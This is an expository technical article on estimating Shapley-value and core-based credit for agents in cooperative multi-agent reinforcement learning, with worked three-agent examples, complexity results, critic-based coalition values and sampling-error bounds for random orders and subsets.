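# Estimating Shapley and core credit by random coalition sampling in multi-agent learning

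## Shared rewards, coalitions and the cost of counting them all

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. After they have all acted, their shared environment usually returns a single number, the team reward. Working out how much of that reward each agent deserves is the credit assignment problem. *HySTAR* (2026) still lists it as a central challenge of the field, and *COSAC* (2026) describes the same difficulty in teams of language models that work in sequence toward one reward.

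Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups form and divide what they earn, offers two standard ways to assign credit for a shared reward, the Shapley value and the core. Both start from what every subgroup of the team would have achieved. The number of subgroups doubles with each added agent, so learning systems estimate the credits from a random sample of subgroups. This sampling adds its own error to the signal the agents learn from.

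### One reward, many policies

An agent's policy gives a probability to each available action for any observation. At every time step, each agent observes its own part of the environment and draws an action from its policy. Together, these actions form the joint action, which moves the environment to a new state and produces one reward shared by all agents. The agents try to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted.

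Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy so that actions with good results become more probable. For agent i the update is an average, over sampled situations, of

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) × Aᵢ(s, a)

where πᵢ is the agent's policy, oᵢ its observation, aᵢ its action, s the state and a the joint action. The first factor is the direction in parameter space that makes aᵢ more likely, and it depends on agent i alone. The second factor, Aᵢ, is the credit signal: a single number for each agent, whose sign decides whether the action becomes more or less likely and whose size scales the change.

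Most methods train a critic, a learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the team's return from a state s and a joint action a. Averaging Q over the actions the policies would choose gives V(s), the return the team can expect from that state. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better the joint action is than the team's usual behaviour. The simplest credit signal is the same A for every agent.

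Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a warehouse in which agents A, B and C carry a fridge while agent D does nothing. A shared advantage reinforces D's idleness as much as the others' lifting. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, give a numerical example. Agent 1 tries an action whose advantage is 5 when agent 2 behaves as usual, but agent 2 tries a poor action in the same step and the joint advantage is −5. Both agents receive −5, so agent 1 becomes less likely to repeat a good action.

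The problem is noise. Over many samples, agent 2 mostly behaves as usual and agent 1's action earns its 5. The multi-agent policy gradient theorem, which Zhao and Xie restate, guarantees that the shared signal moves each agent in the right direction in expectation. But training uses finite batches, and Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) observed in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that each agent's gradient becomes very noisy when many teammates explore at once. The main reason to use individual credit is therefore to reduce variance, and a noisy estimate of that credit can cancel the reduction.

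COMA, Foerster and colleagues' remedy, changes one agent's action at a time while holding its teammates' actions fixed. It subtracts from Q the average of Q over the actions the agent could have taken. This works well when each agent is indispensable, but badly when agents can replace one another. Suppose agent 1 in a team of three holds a key, and agents 2 and 3 can each carry a box. The team earns 6 if agent 1 and at least one carrier take part, and 0 otherwise. When all three take part, the team earns 6 whatever agent 2 does, so COMA gives agent 2 zero credit. Agent 3 gets zero for the same reason, although the box cannot move without a carrier. Each carrier changes the reward only when the other is absent, so their contribution shows up only in smaller groups.

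### The Shapley value: average contribution

A coalition is any subset of the agents, including the empty set and the whole team, which game theorists call the grand coalition and write as N. The coalition value v(C) measures what coalition C achieves, with v(∅) = 0. In the three-agent example, v is 6 for {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}, and 0 for the other five coalitions. An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is the coalition's value with the agent minus its value without the agent.

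Marginal contributions depend on who is already there. Agent 2 adds 6 to {1} and nothing to {1,3}. Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, was to average them over all the orders in which the team could assemble. With three agents there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
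| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are (4, 1, 1). Each row sums to 6 because the contributions in any order raise the team's value from 0 to v(N), so the averages also sum to 6. The property that the agents' credits sum to the value of the whole team is called efficiency.

Many orders repeat the same comparison. Agent 1 arrives last in two of the six, and both times it joins {2,3}. Grouping the orders by the coalition C that agent i finds on arrival gives the subset formula:

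φᵢ = Σ over C ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of agents and |C| is the size of C. The factorials count the ways to order the agents who come before i and those who come after. For agent 1, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 each for {2} and {3}, and 1/3 for {2,3}. The weighted sum is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The weights correspond to drawing a size from 0 to n − 1 with equal chances and then a coalition of that size, so not all coalitions are equally likely. Giving every coalition the same weight would instead assign 4.5 to agent 1 and 1.5 to each carrier, a total of 7.5 for a team that earned 6.

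The formula is usually defended by axioms. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out Shapley's theorem that the formula is the only rule that is efficient, treats interchangeable agents alike, gives nothing to an agent who never adds anything, and gives each agent in the sum of two games the sum of its credits in each. Serrano regards the last condition, additivity, as mostly a mathematical convenience. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the same formula follows if one replaces additivity and the condition on agents who add nothing with a requirement that an agent's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions.

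### The core: no subgroup underpaid

Under the Shapley credits, agents 1 and 2 together receive 5, but they could earn 6 without agent 3. A coalition's deficit is the amount by which its value exceeds the total credit of its members, so {1,2} has a deficit of 1. The core is the set of efficient allocations in which no coalition has a positive deficit, which means that the credits of the members of every coalition C add up to at least v(C).

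In the three-agent example, the only core allocation is (6, 0, 0). The credits x₁, x₂ and x₃ sum to 6, and coalition {1,2} must receive at least 6, so agent 3 receives at most 0. Agent 3 must also receive at least v({3}) = 0, so x₃ = 0. The same argument with {1,3} gives x₂ = 0, which leaves x₁ = 6.

In economics, the core is used to predict which agreements will survive when any group can leave. Policies in a training run can't leave, so using the core there needs a different justification. Ji and colleagues treat the core conditions as minimums on credit. If a subgroup's joint action looks promising, its members should together receive enough credit to reinforce it. They also note the drawback seen here, that a core allocation can give all the credit to one agent. This is a problem because a carrier with zero credit is not reinforced for carrying.

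Some games have no core allocation. Serrano's example is majority voting among three players, where any two or more earn 1 and a single player earns 0. A core allocation would have to give each of the three pairs at least 1, which adds up to 3. But the players have only 1 to share, and each player's credit counts in two pairs, so the pairs' credits add up to only 2. Olga Bondareva and Shapley independently found a general test of the same form in the 1960s. Each agent divides one unit of time among its coalitions, and the core is nonempty exactly when no such schedule is worth more than v(N). In the voting game, if each player spends half the time in each of their two pairs, the schedule is worth 1.5, while the grand coalition is worth 1.

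The least core can be used in such cases. *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) gives it as a linear program that finds the smallest slack e for which some efficient allocation gives every coalition C at least v(C) − e. In the voting game, e is 1/3, and each player receives a third. In the three-agent example, e is 0, so the least core is the core. The Shapley credits (4, 1, 1) would need a slack of 1 there.

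The Shapley value and the core do agree in one important class. A game is convex if

v(C ∪ D) + v(C ∩ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D)

for all coalitions C and D. Equivalently, an agent's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins grows. Shapley proved in 1971 that a convex game has a nonempty core with the Shapley value inside it, a theorem that the survey *The Complexity of Matching Games* (2022) restates. The three-agent example fails the test: for C = {1,2} and D = {1,3} the left side is 6 + 0 and the right side is 12. It does satisfy a weaker condition, superadditivity, under which two coalitions with no member in common never lose by merging.

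Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) confuse the two conditions in *Shapley Q-value*, one of the early papers to use Shapley credits in deep multi-agent learning. They define convex games by superadditivity and conclude that the Shapley value must lie in the core, but the three-agent example is a counterexample. They use this conclusion to argue that Shapley credits guarantee convergence to the best team outcome, which requires at least full convexity. Their experiments do not depend on this argument. However, two agents who can do the same job are enough to break convexity, and teams with spare capacity are not unusual. Ji and colleagues note more generally that games arising in stochastic multi-agent tasks can be nonconvex and can even have an empty core.

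### The count

An exact calculation needs v(C) for every coalition.

| Agents | Coalitions (2ⁿ) | Orders (n!) | Core constraints (2ⁿ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last column has one condition for each nonempty coalition, including the efficiency equation for the grand coalition. Computing the Shapley value by going through orders is wasteful, since the 3.6 million orders of ten agents pass through only 1,024 different coalitions. Zhao and Xie state that the amount of computation grows factorially, which is true of this method. With the subset formula, it still grows exponentially.

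A learning system needs new credits at every time step of every batch, because coalition values depend on the state and the joint action, and change whenever the policies do. For a batch of 1,000 time steps, ten agents require about a million coalition values and twenty agents about a billion. With a hundred agents and a critic that evaluates a billion coalitions per second, a single time step would take about 40 trillion years. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the unstable training of existing Shapley-based algorithms to the number of coalition values they must learn.

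### Hardness results and easy cases

A problem can have a huge number of possibilities and still be easy to solve. A list of n items has n! possible orderings, but computers can sort it quickly without checking each one. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, examined whether similar shortcuts exist for coalitions. This question is meaningful only for games with a short description. If the input is a table of all 2ⁿ coalition values, an algorithm that reads the whole table counts as efficient, because its running time is modest relative to the size of its input.

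One such game is weighted majority voting, in which each player has a weight and a coalition earns 1 if it holds more than half the total. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value in this game is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They take a set of whole numbers, make each one a player's weight, and add a player of weight 1. The new player turns a losing coalition into a winning one exactly when the coalition's weights sum to half the original total. In the instances they use, all such coalitions have the same size, so the new player's Shapley value is a known constant times the number of ways to split the set into two parts with equal sums. A fast method for computing the value would therefore also be a fast way to count those splits.

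The three-agent example is a game of this kind, with weights 2, 1 and 1 and the prize scaled up to 6. The core of a majority game, by contrast, is easy to find. It is nonempty exactly when some player belongs to every winning coalition, which is quick to check by removing each player in turn and seeing whether the rest still win. Deng and Papadimitriou remark in passing that the core is empty whenever there are two distinct minimal majorities. This cannot be right, since {1,2} and {1,3} are both minimal majorities in the three-agent example and (6, 0, 0) is in its core.

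In their main example, the graph game, the difficulty is reversed and the Shapley value is easier to compute than the core, so neither solution is easier in general. The players are points in a network with a weight on each link, and a coalition earns the total weight of the links among its members. Each player's Shapley value is half the total weight of its links, so computing the values for all n players takes about n² additions. But if weights may be negative, deciding whether an allocation lies outside the core, or whether the core is empty, is NP-complete, and finding the smallest slack e is hard too. The core is empty exactly when the players can be split into two groups with links of negative total weight between them, and finding such a split is a form of the maximum-cut problem, a standard hard problem on networks. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) has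 matching results for marginal contribution networks, which describe a game by a list of rules that each add a value when certain agents are present.

Even approximating the Shapley value can be hard. Yan and Procaccia cite a result by Bachrach and colleagues that no polynomial-time randomised algorithm can confine the value to a very narrow interval, and one by Balkanski and colleagues that uniformly drawn coalitions are not enough to approximate it in some games. These worst-case results do not rule out rougher estimates in ordinary games.

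The easy cases are easy mostly because they limit how many agents interact at once. Any game can be split into dividends, one for each coalition. A coalition's dividend is what remains of its value after subtracting the dividends of the smaller coalitions inside it. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the coalition's members. In the three-agent example, {1,2} and {1,3} have dividends of 6 each, and {1,2,3} has 6 − 12 = −6, which corrects for counting the same value of 6 twice, once with each carrier. Agent 1 gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and each carrier gets 3 − 2 = 1. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) reviews k-additive games, in which coalitions of more than k agents have a dividend of zero. Graph games are the case k = 2. A 2-additive game with 100 agents has at most 5,050 nonzero dividends, compared with about 10³⁰ coalition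 values.

Other kinds of structure also reduce the computation needed. If all link weights in a graph game are nonnegative, the game is convex and a network-flow calculation tests core membership in polynomial time. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) lists convex games and assignment games, which match two sides of a market, as classes with an efficiently computable core. In uniform matching games, a coalition earns the largest number of pairs it can form along the links of a network. Computing the Shapley value of these games is #P-complete in general but takes polynomial time on trees, according to *The Complexity of Matching Games*. Interchangeable agents reduce the number of distinct coalition values, so a team with 50 identical members of one type and 50 of another has only 51 × 51 = 2,601,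 but agents in different places taking different actions are seldom interchangeable.

A learning system rarely has a list of links or dividends, but it has a critic that returns a number for any coalition. Deng and Papadimitriou considered games given as a procedure for computing v(C), and pointed out that their hardness results carry over to this case while their fast algorithms may not. One could restrict the critic to a 2-additive form and read off exact Shapley credits, but they would be the credits of a different game. No 2-additive critic can represent the three-agent example, for instance, because that game has a three-way dividend of −6. The alternative is to keep the general critic and evaluate it on M randomly chosen coalitions or orders.

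## Giving a coalition a value when only the whole team is observed

Training data do not show what a coalition would have earned on its own. Each record holds a state, the actions of all the agents and one team reward, so the agents outside the coalition were acting too. Before sampling any coalitions, a designer has to decide what to assume those agents did instead.

One option is to run the task again with some agents switched off. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, did this to explain the behaviour of agents that had finished training. With 1,000 samples per agent, a team of five took about ten hours on a six-core processor. Nobody can afford that at every time step of training, so learning systems query the critic instead. The critic needs an input for every agent, and the usual recipe is

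v(C) = Q(s, a_C, b_{N∖C}) − Q(s, b_N)

where a_C stands for the actions that the members of C took, and b for the substitute inputs of everyone else. The second term makes v(∅) = 0. Methods differ mainly in their choice of b.

### What the absent agents do

The simplest method, used by Wang and colleagues, is to join the agents' action vectors end to end and replace the absent agents' entries with zeros, which keeps the input the same length for every coalition. In their theory, v(C) is the best return that coalition C could earn by itself, but their algorithm, SQDDPG, has no data on that return. They also considered it unstable to learn separate values with and without agent i and then subtract them, so SQDDPG uses a network to predict each marginal contribution directly, without computing v(C). The loss compares the team's return only with the sum of the agents' credits, so for a joint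 action that earns 6, credits of (4, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) fit equally well. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned marginal contribution but divides half of the team's value equally among the agents, because an agent with a badly estimated contribution may otherwise go unrewarded for a long time.

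*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) uses an ordinary critic and replaces the absent agents' actions with a default action. If the default is a real action such as standing still, v(C) is what C achieves while the others do nothing, as in the three-agent example so far. But in the paper's experiments on the video game StarCraft II, the default is the zero vector. Critics usually receive a discrete action as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen action and zeros elsewhere, a coding in which the zero vector doesn't match any action.

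Li and colleagues also define the value of a coalition C as v(N) − v(N∖C), the amount the team loses when C switches to the default. This leaves the Shapley values the same, because reversing every order of arrival turns one set of marginal contributions into the other, but it changes the core. The three-agent team loses 6 without agent 1 and 6 without the two carriers, so {1} and {2,3} would each have to receive the full 6, and no core allocation exists.

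If the default is a real action, it can be chosen in several ways. Heuillet and colleagues compared three substitutes in Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from shared trees: doing nothing, acting at random and copying a random teammate's action. The team earned about 450 in total. Shapley values with idle substitutes differed by 73.1 on average from those with copied actions, and the idle version gave the higher values. The researchers attribute this to the damage that moving substitutes do, such as stripping trees bare. But Shapley values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the full team's value minus that of a team made up only of substitutes, and v(N) doesn't depend on the substitute. Lower credits overall therefore mean that the team of substitutes earns more than an idle team, so a likelier explanation is that the substitutes were picking apples.

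The first version of *CORA* (Ji, Xu and Wang, 2025), a method that assigns credit by the core, replaces the action of each agent outside coalition C with the one it would take if it were not exploring. This is the most likely action when actions are discrete and the mean action when they are continuous. The coalition's value is the gain from its members' exploratory actions while the other agents behave as usual. If an agent already took its most likely action, adding it to a coalition doesn't change the coalition's value, so its Shapley credit is zero.

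This substitute can also make credits jump. Suppose each agent in the three-agent example takes part with probability p, and all three happen to take part. If p is slightly below one half, each agent's most likely action is to stay out, and the Shapley credits are (4, 1, 1). If p is slightly above one half, each agent's most likely action is to take part, and all the credits are zero.

The 2026 revision of CORA avoids the jump by averaging the critic over the absent agents' current policies:

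v(C) = E[ Q(s, a_C, a′_{N∖C}) ] − V(s), with each a′ⱼ drawn from πⱼ

Now v(N) is the advantage A(s, a), and v(C) measures how much C's actions improve on the team's average behaviour. Zhao and Xie's general baseline fits the same scheme. It averages Q over the policies of any group G, and Q(s, a) minus that average equals v(N) − v(N∖G). This gives COMA when G is a single agent and the shared advantage when G is the whole team.

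With p = 1/2, the three-agent team has an expected value of V(s) = 2.25, and the advantage when all three take part is 3.75. The Shapley credits are (2.75, 0.5, 0.5). The core is now empty because {1,2} is worth 3.75 and {3} is worth 0.75, which add up to 4.5, more than the 3.75 available. Agent 3 has a positive value alone because the others may take part anyway. The least core gives (3, 0.375, 0.375) with a slack of 0.375, whereas the core with idle substitutes gave the carriers nothing.

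### A payoff table with credits of opposite sign

Suppose agent 1 can lift a crate or wait, and agent 2 can steady it or wait. Lifting an unsteadied crate drops it.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 steadies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 lifts | −6 | 4 |

Under the current policies, agent 1 lifts with probability 0.2 and agent 2 steadies with probability 0.9. In the sampled step, agent 1 lifts, agent 2 steadies and the team earns 4.

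| Absent agents | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Shapley credit, agent 1 | Shapley credit, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (default action) | −6 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Take their most likely action | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Follow their policies (average) | 2.4 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Agent 1's credit is −1 with the default action and 4 with the most likely action. Both are correct Shapley values, but of different games. The default action gives half the weight in agent 1's credit to a situation in which nobody steadies the crate, which is useful if agent 2 might drop out. During training, though, agent 2 steadies the crate nine times out of ten, so lifting earns 3 on average and waiting earns 0. A credit of −1 would make agent 1 lift less often. The policy average suits a policy update best here because it reflects how the teammates currently behave.

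### Errors that remain after counting every coalition

Evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions would eliminate the sampling error but not the errors in the coalition values. One source of those errors is extrapolation, because the critic learns from joint actions the team executed, and a neural network can be badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data.

Some substitutes for absent agents' actions create more unusual inputs than others. A one-hot action is never all zeros, so using zero vectors puts every coalition except the grand coalition outside an ordinary critic's training data. SQDDPG does train its network on masked inputs, but without a separate target for each coalition. Substituting each absent agent's most likely action gives a valid joint action, but one that can be rare in the data. If ten agents each independently take their most likely action 40% of the time, all ten do so together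 about once in 10,000 steps.

Drawing the substitute actions from the current policies is safer. When agents choose independently given the state, replacing some of their actions with fresh draws leaves the distribution of joint actions unchanged. A critic trained on data from the current policies therefore receives inputs typical of its training data. A particular combination may still be new, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions.

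Overestimates for untried joint actions do more harm in the core than in the Shapley value. A Shapley credit is a weighted sum of coalition values, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the core, an underestimate only makes one condition easier to satisfy, while an overestimate can shift credit to agents who haven't earned it. In the first version of CORA, Ji and colleagues argue that later experience corrects such errors, because the extra credit leads agents to try the overrated combination. This is plausible in a small game where a bad trial wastes one step, but less convincing when failures have serious consequences or there are millions of combinations to correct.

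The policy average adds an error of its own. For one absent agent with a few discrete actions, one can sum over the actions exactly, as *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. It also gives the alternative of averaging over K random draws from the policy. Five absent agents with ten actions each would need 100,000 terms, so larger groups usually require sampling:

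v̂(C) = (1/K) Σₖ Q(s, a_C, a⁽ᵏ⁾_{N∖C}) − V(s)

The variance of this estimate is the variance of Q over the absent agents' actions, divided by K. The revised CORA uses K = 16 or 64. In the three-agent example with p = 1/2, the standard error of v̂({1}) is 0.65 for K = 16 and 0.32 for K = 64, even with a perfect critic. Both errors are large relative to a carrier's Shapley credit, which is 0.5.

If the system makes fresh draws every time it samples a coalition, this noise averages out of a Shapley estimate as M grows. If the system instead evaluates each coalition once and stores the result, the noise remains even when every coalition is covered. In the least core, the noise doesn't average out either way. The coalitions with the largest deficits determine the slack e, and noise inflates some of those deficits, so the estimated slack is too high on average. Each additional noisy coalition is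 another chance for a large error.

### Two critics, or a quadratic one

To limit overestimates, the revised CORA trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. The estimates often differ for a joint action with little data behind it, and the lower one is less likely to be far too high. However, taking the minimum introduces a downward bias, which averages about 0.56σ if the two errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Because σ tends to be larger for unfamiliar joint actions, this penalises good combinations that the team has only just discovered. Taking the minimum also does little to prevent overestimates when both critics have learned the same error from the same data.

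Ji and colleagues deal with the inner noise separately, by restricting the form of the critic:

Q(s, a) = b(s) + Σᵢ ⟨uᵢ(s), aᵢ⟩ + Σ_{i<j} aᵢᵀ Wᵢⱼ(s) aⱼ

Here b(s) is a baseline for the state, the vector uᵢ(s) contains a score for each of agent i's actions, the matrix Wᵢⱼ(s) contains a score for each pairing of actions by agents i and j, and aᵢ is agent i's action as a one-hot vector. Because no term contains the same agent's action twice and the agents draw their actions independently, replacing an absent agent's one-hot vector with its action probabilities gives exactly the critic's average output over that agent's policy. This takes one evaluation of the critic instead of K and avoids the noise from inner sampling.

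Zhao and Xie similarly feed policy probabilities into a linear critic layer. Linearity also makes the average exact, but a layer linear in the joint action has no terms for how one agent's action affects the value of another's.

A quadratic critic includes pairwise effects but no higher-order ones, so it misses the three-way effect in the three-agent example. If all eight joint actions are equally common, the best quadratic fit is wrong by 0.75 on each, and it predicts 6.75 when all three agents take part. The Shapley credits become (3, 0.75, 0.75) instead of (2.75, 0.5, 0.5), so each carrier receives 50% too much. More data or more coalitions won't correct this. But the bias of 0.25 per agent is smaller than the standard error of 0.65 in a single coalition value with K = 16. The quadratic critic is attractive when K must be small and most interactions involve two agents.

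### Predicting coalition values from other coalitions

Another approach is to evaluate a sample of coalitions, train a model on the results and use it to predict the rest. Wang, Yang and Jia (2021) tested this in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*. Their players are training examples, and v(C) is the accuracy of a classifier trained on C, so each value requires a new training run. Their model is a small neural network whose input is a list of zeros and ones marking the members of C.

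Fifteen examples from the Iris flower dataset form 32,768 coalitions. Once about 500 had been evaluated, predicting the values of the rest substantially reduced the error in both the Shapley and least-core estimates. A linear model with interaction terms for small groups did poorly. The paper attributes this to interactions among larger groups.

The predictions reduce sampling error but introduce bias. In Wang, Yang and Jia's bound for Shapley estimation, the extra error is γcn, where γ is the share of predicted values, n is the number of players and c depends on the model's errors. This term does not shrink with more samples. They call it negligible because c has a factor of 2ⁿ in its denominator, but the numerator of c contains the total error over all 2ⁿ coalitions, which normally grows just as fast. If the average error per coalition is ε and the errors are evenly spread, the bound allows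 an extra error of about 2γε per player, which is plausible because each marginal contribution is the difference between two values that may both be wrong.

In reinforcement learning, the critic already predicts coalition values with little compute, so adding a second model to predict them is less useful. A second model is more useful when each value requires a new run, as in the language-model teams of *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), where an absent agent's output is empty, masked or produced by a frozen policy. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* describes another approach, earlier work by Han and colleagues that estimated coalition values with learned models of the environment's state transitions and rewards. Errors in such models can build up over long simulations.

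Real evaluations are most useful for very small and very large coalitions. Wang, Yang and Jia prove that computing only v(∅) and v(N) exactly improves the worst-case bound on the Shapley error by a factor of order √n. With ten agents, an error in v(N) enters each agent's credit with weight 1/10, while an error in the value of a five-agent coalition enters its members' credits with weight 1/1,260. A critic with policy averaging is usually most reliable for the empty and full coalitions, because v(∅) is zero by definition and v(N) uses the joint action the team took.

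## Estimating Shapley values from random orders and subsets

The Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which a team could assemble, so averaging over a random sample of orders estimates it. *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (Illés and Kerényi, 2019) traces the method to a 2009 paper by Javier Castro and colleagues. The method needs only a procedure that returns v(C) for any coalition C, which a critic provides.

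### Sampling orders

One credit estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw an order of the n agents at random, with all n! orders equally likely.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the agents one at a time in that order.
3. After each addition, evaluate the coalition and record the change in value as the new agent's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat for M orders and average each agent's M contributions.

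If Cᵢ(π) is the coalition that agent i finds on arrival in order π, the estimate is

φ̂ᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ [ v(Cᵢ(πₘ) ∪ {i}) − v(Cᵢ(πₘ)) ]

This estimate is unbiased for any number of samples M. All orders are equally likely, so the expected value of one recorded contribution is its average over the n! orders, which is the Shapley value φᵢ. The average of M such contributions has the same expected value.

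The estimated credits also sum to v(N) − v(∅), as the exact Shapley values do. The contributions in any one order take the team's value from v(∅) to v(N), so they add up to that difference, and averaging over any number of orders preserves the sum.

A single order can still give a poor estimate. In the three-agent example, each order gives the full credit of 6 to one agent, so none comes close to the true credits of (4, 1, 1).

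Each order requires only n − 1 new coalition values, or 29 for a team of thirty, because v(∅) is zero and v(N) needs to be evaluated just once.

### Sampling subsets and the Banzhaf mistake

One can also sample the coalition directly, using the weights in the subset formula as probabilities. For agent i, this means drawing a size uniformly from 0 to n − 1, drawing a random coalition C of that size from the other agents, and recording v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C). This estimate is also unbiased.

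Drawing separate samples for each agent takes more evaluations. Heuillet and colleagues did this with two runs of the task per draw, or 2Mn runs in all. Sampling orders takes about half as many evaluations, because each coalition value is used for both the agent who has just joined and the agent who joins next. Separate draws also lose exact efficiency. In the three-agent example with M = 5, each credit is as accurate as it would be with five orders, but the three credits add up to 6 only on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With orders, the errors cancel in the sum, because an order that assigns the 6 to agent 1 assigns nothing to the carriers.

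Adding an equal share of the shortfall to every agent restores the correct total. This never increases the sum of the squared errors, but it gives some credit to agents who contribute nothing.

A more serious mistake is to choose the coalition by flipping a fair coin for each teammate. This makes all coalitions equally likely, so the estimate converges to the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power, instead of the Shapley value. In the three-agent example, the Banzhaf value is (4.5, 1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 1.5 too much. Taking more samples doesn't correct this error. The mistake is easy to make. Heuillet and colleagues' pseudocode, for example, has a step that samples a coalition but doesn't give the probabilities.

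The two sampling rules favor very different coalition sizes in larger teams. With thirty agents, coin flips produce a coalition of 10 to 19 teammates 94% of the time, while the Shapley weights give those sizes a combined probability of one third. The empty coalition has a probability of 1/30 under the Shapley weights and about one in 537 million under coin flips. If a task fails unless all thirty agents take part, each agent's Shapley value is a thirtieth of the reward, but its Banzhaf value is practically zero because coin flips almost never select all 29 teammates.

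Multiplying each contribution by its Shapley probability divided by its sampling probability would correct the bias. For the empty coalition in a team of thirty, that factor is about 18 million, so a rare draw would dominate the average. Drawing the coalition's size first avoids such large weights.

### How many orders are enough

Let σᵢ² be the variance of agent i's marginal contribution in one random order. Agent 1 adds 6 in four of the six orders and 0 in the other two, so the mean is 4, the mean square is 24 and the variance is 24 − 16 = 8. Agent 2 adds 6 in one order of six, which gives a variance of 6 − 1 = 5. The average over M independent orders has variance σᵢ²/M and standard error σᵢ/√M, so halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

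With M = 5, agent 1's standard error is 1.26, about a third of its credit. Agent 2's is 1, as large as its credit. All five of agent 2's draws are zero with probability (5/6)⁵ = 0.40, so this carrier receives no credit in about two updates out of five, although it deserves some. Its estimate is 1.2 with probability 0.40 and at least 2.4 otherwise.

*Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) suggests monitoring the variance of the sampled contributions to judge the error. This works for large samples but can mislead in small ones. If five sampled contributions are all zero but the true credit is not, the sample variance and the estimated standard error are both zero, even though the estimate is wrong by the full amount of the credit.

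Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without knowing the variance. If an agent's contributions lie in a range of width r, its estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ when

M ≥ (r² / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

For r = 6, an error of at most 1 and 95% confidence, this means 18 × ln 40 = 66.4, or 67 orders. Covering all three agents at once changes 2/δ to 2n/δ and requires 87 orders. If agents can also reduce the team's value, contributions may range from −6 to 6, and the number of orders for a single agent rises fourfold to 266.

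Hoeffding's bound is conservative. For large M, the estimates are approximately normal. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) proves this for order sampling that includes reversed orders. With the normal approximation and the true variances, 31 orders are enough for agent 1 and 20 for agent 2.

Sampling is attractive mainly because the single-agent bound doesn't depend on the number of agents. The same 67 orders take about 600 evaluations for ten agents, out of 1,024 coalitions, and about 1,270 for twenty agents, out of more than a million. With ten agents or fewer, one might as well evaluate every coalition.

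However, a fixed error becomes less useful as the team grows, because each agent's share shrinks. For example, thirty agents might each deserve a thirtieth of the reward, with contributions ranging from zero to the full reward. Hoeffding's inequality then requires 6,640 orders per agent to estimate each credit to within half its size. Taking the variance into account lowers this number. Contributions between 0 and r with mean μ have a variance of at most μ(r − μ), reached when every contribution is all or nothing, as in the three-agent example. Even in that worst case, the normal approximation requires about 450 orders, or 13,000 coalition values. This is a tiny fraction of the billion coalitions, but it is still a lot for one time step.

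### Fixing the coalition sizes

Part of the variance comes from the random size of the coalition an agent joins. Stratified sampling removes this part by fixing the number of draws from each size in advance. Agent 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 6 to any larger one, so one draw from each size gives exactly (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4. Agent 2 adds value only at size 1, where it is equally likely to join {1} or {3}. One draw from each size gives an estimate of 2 or 0, with a variance of 1, compared with 5/3 for three unrestricted draws.

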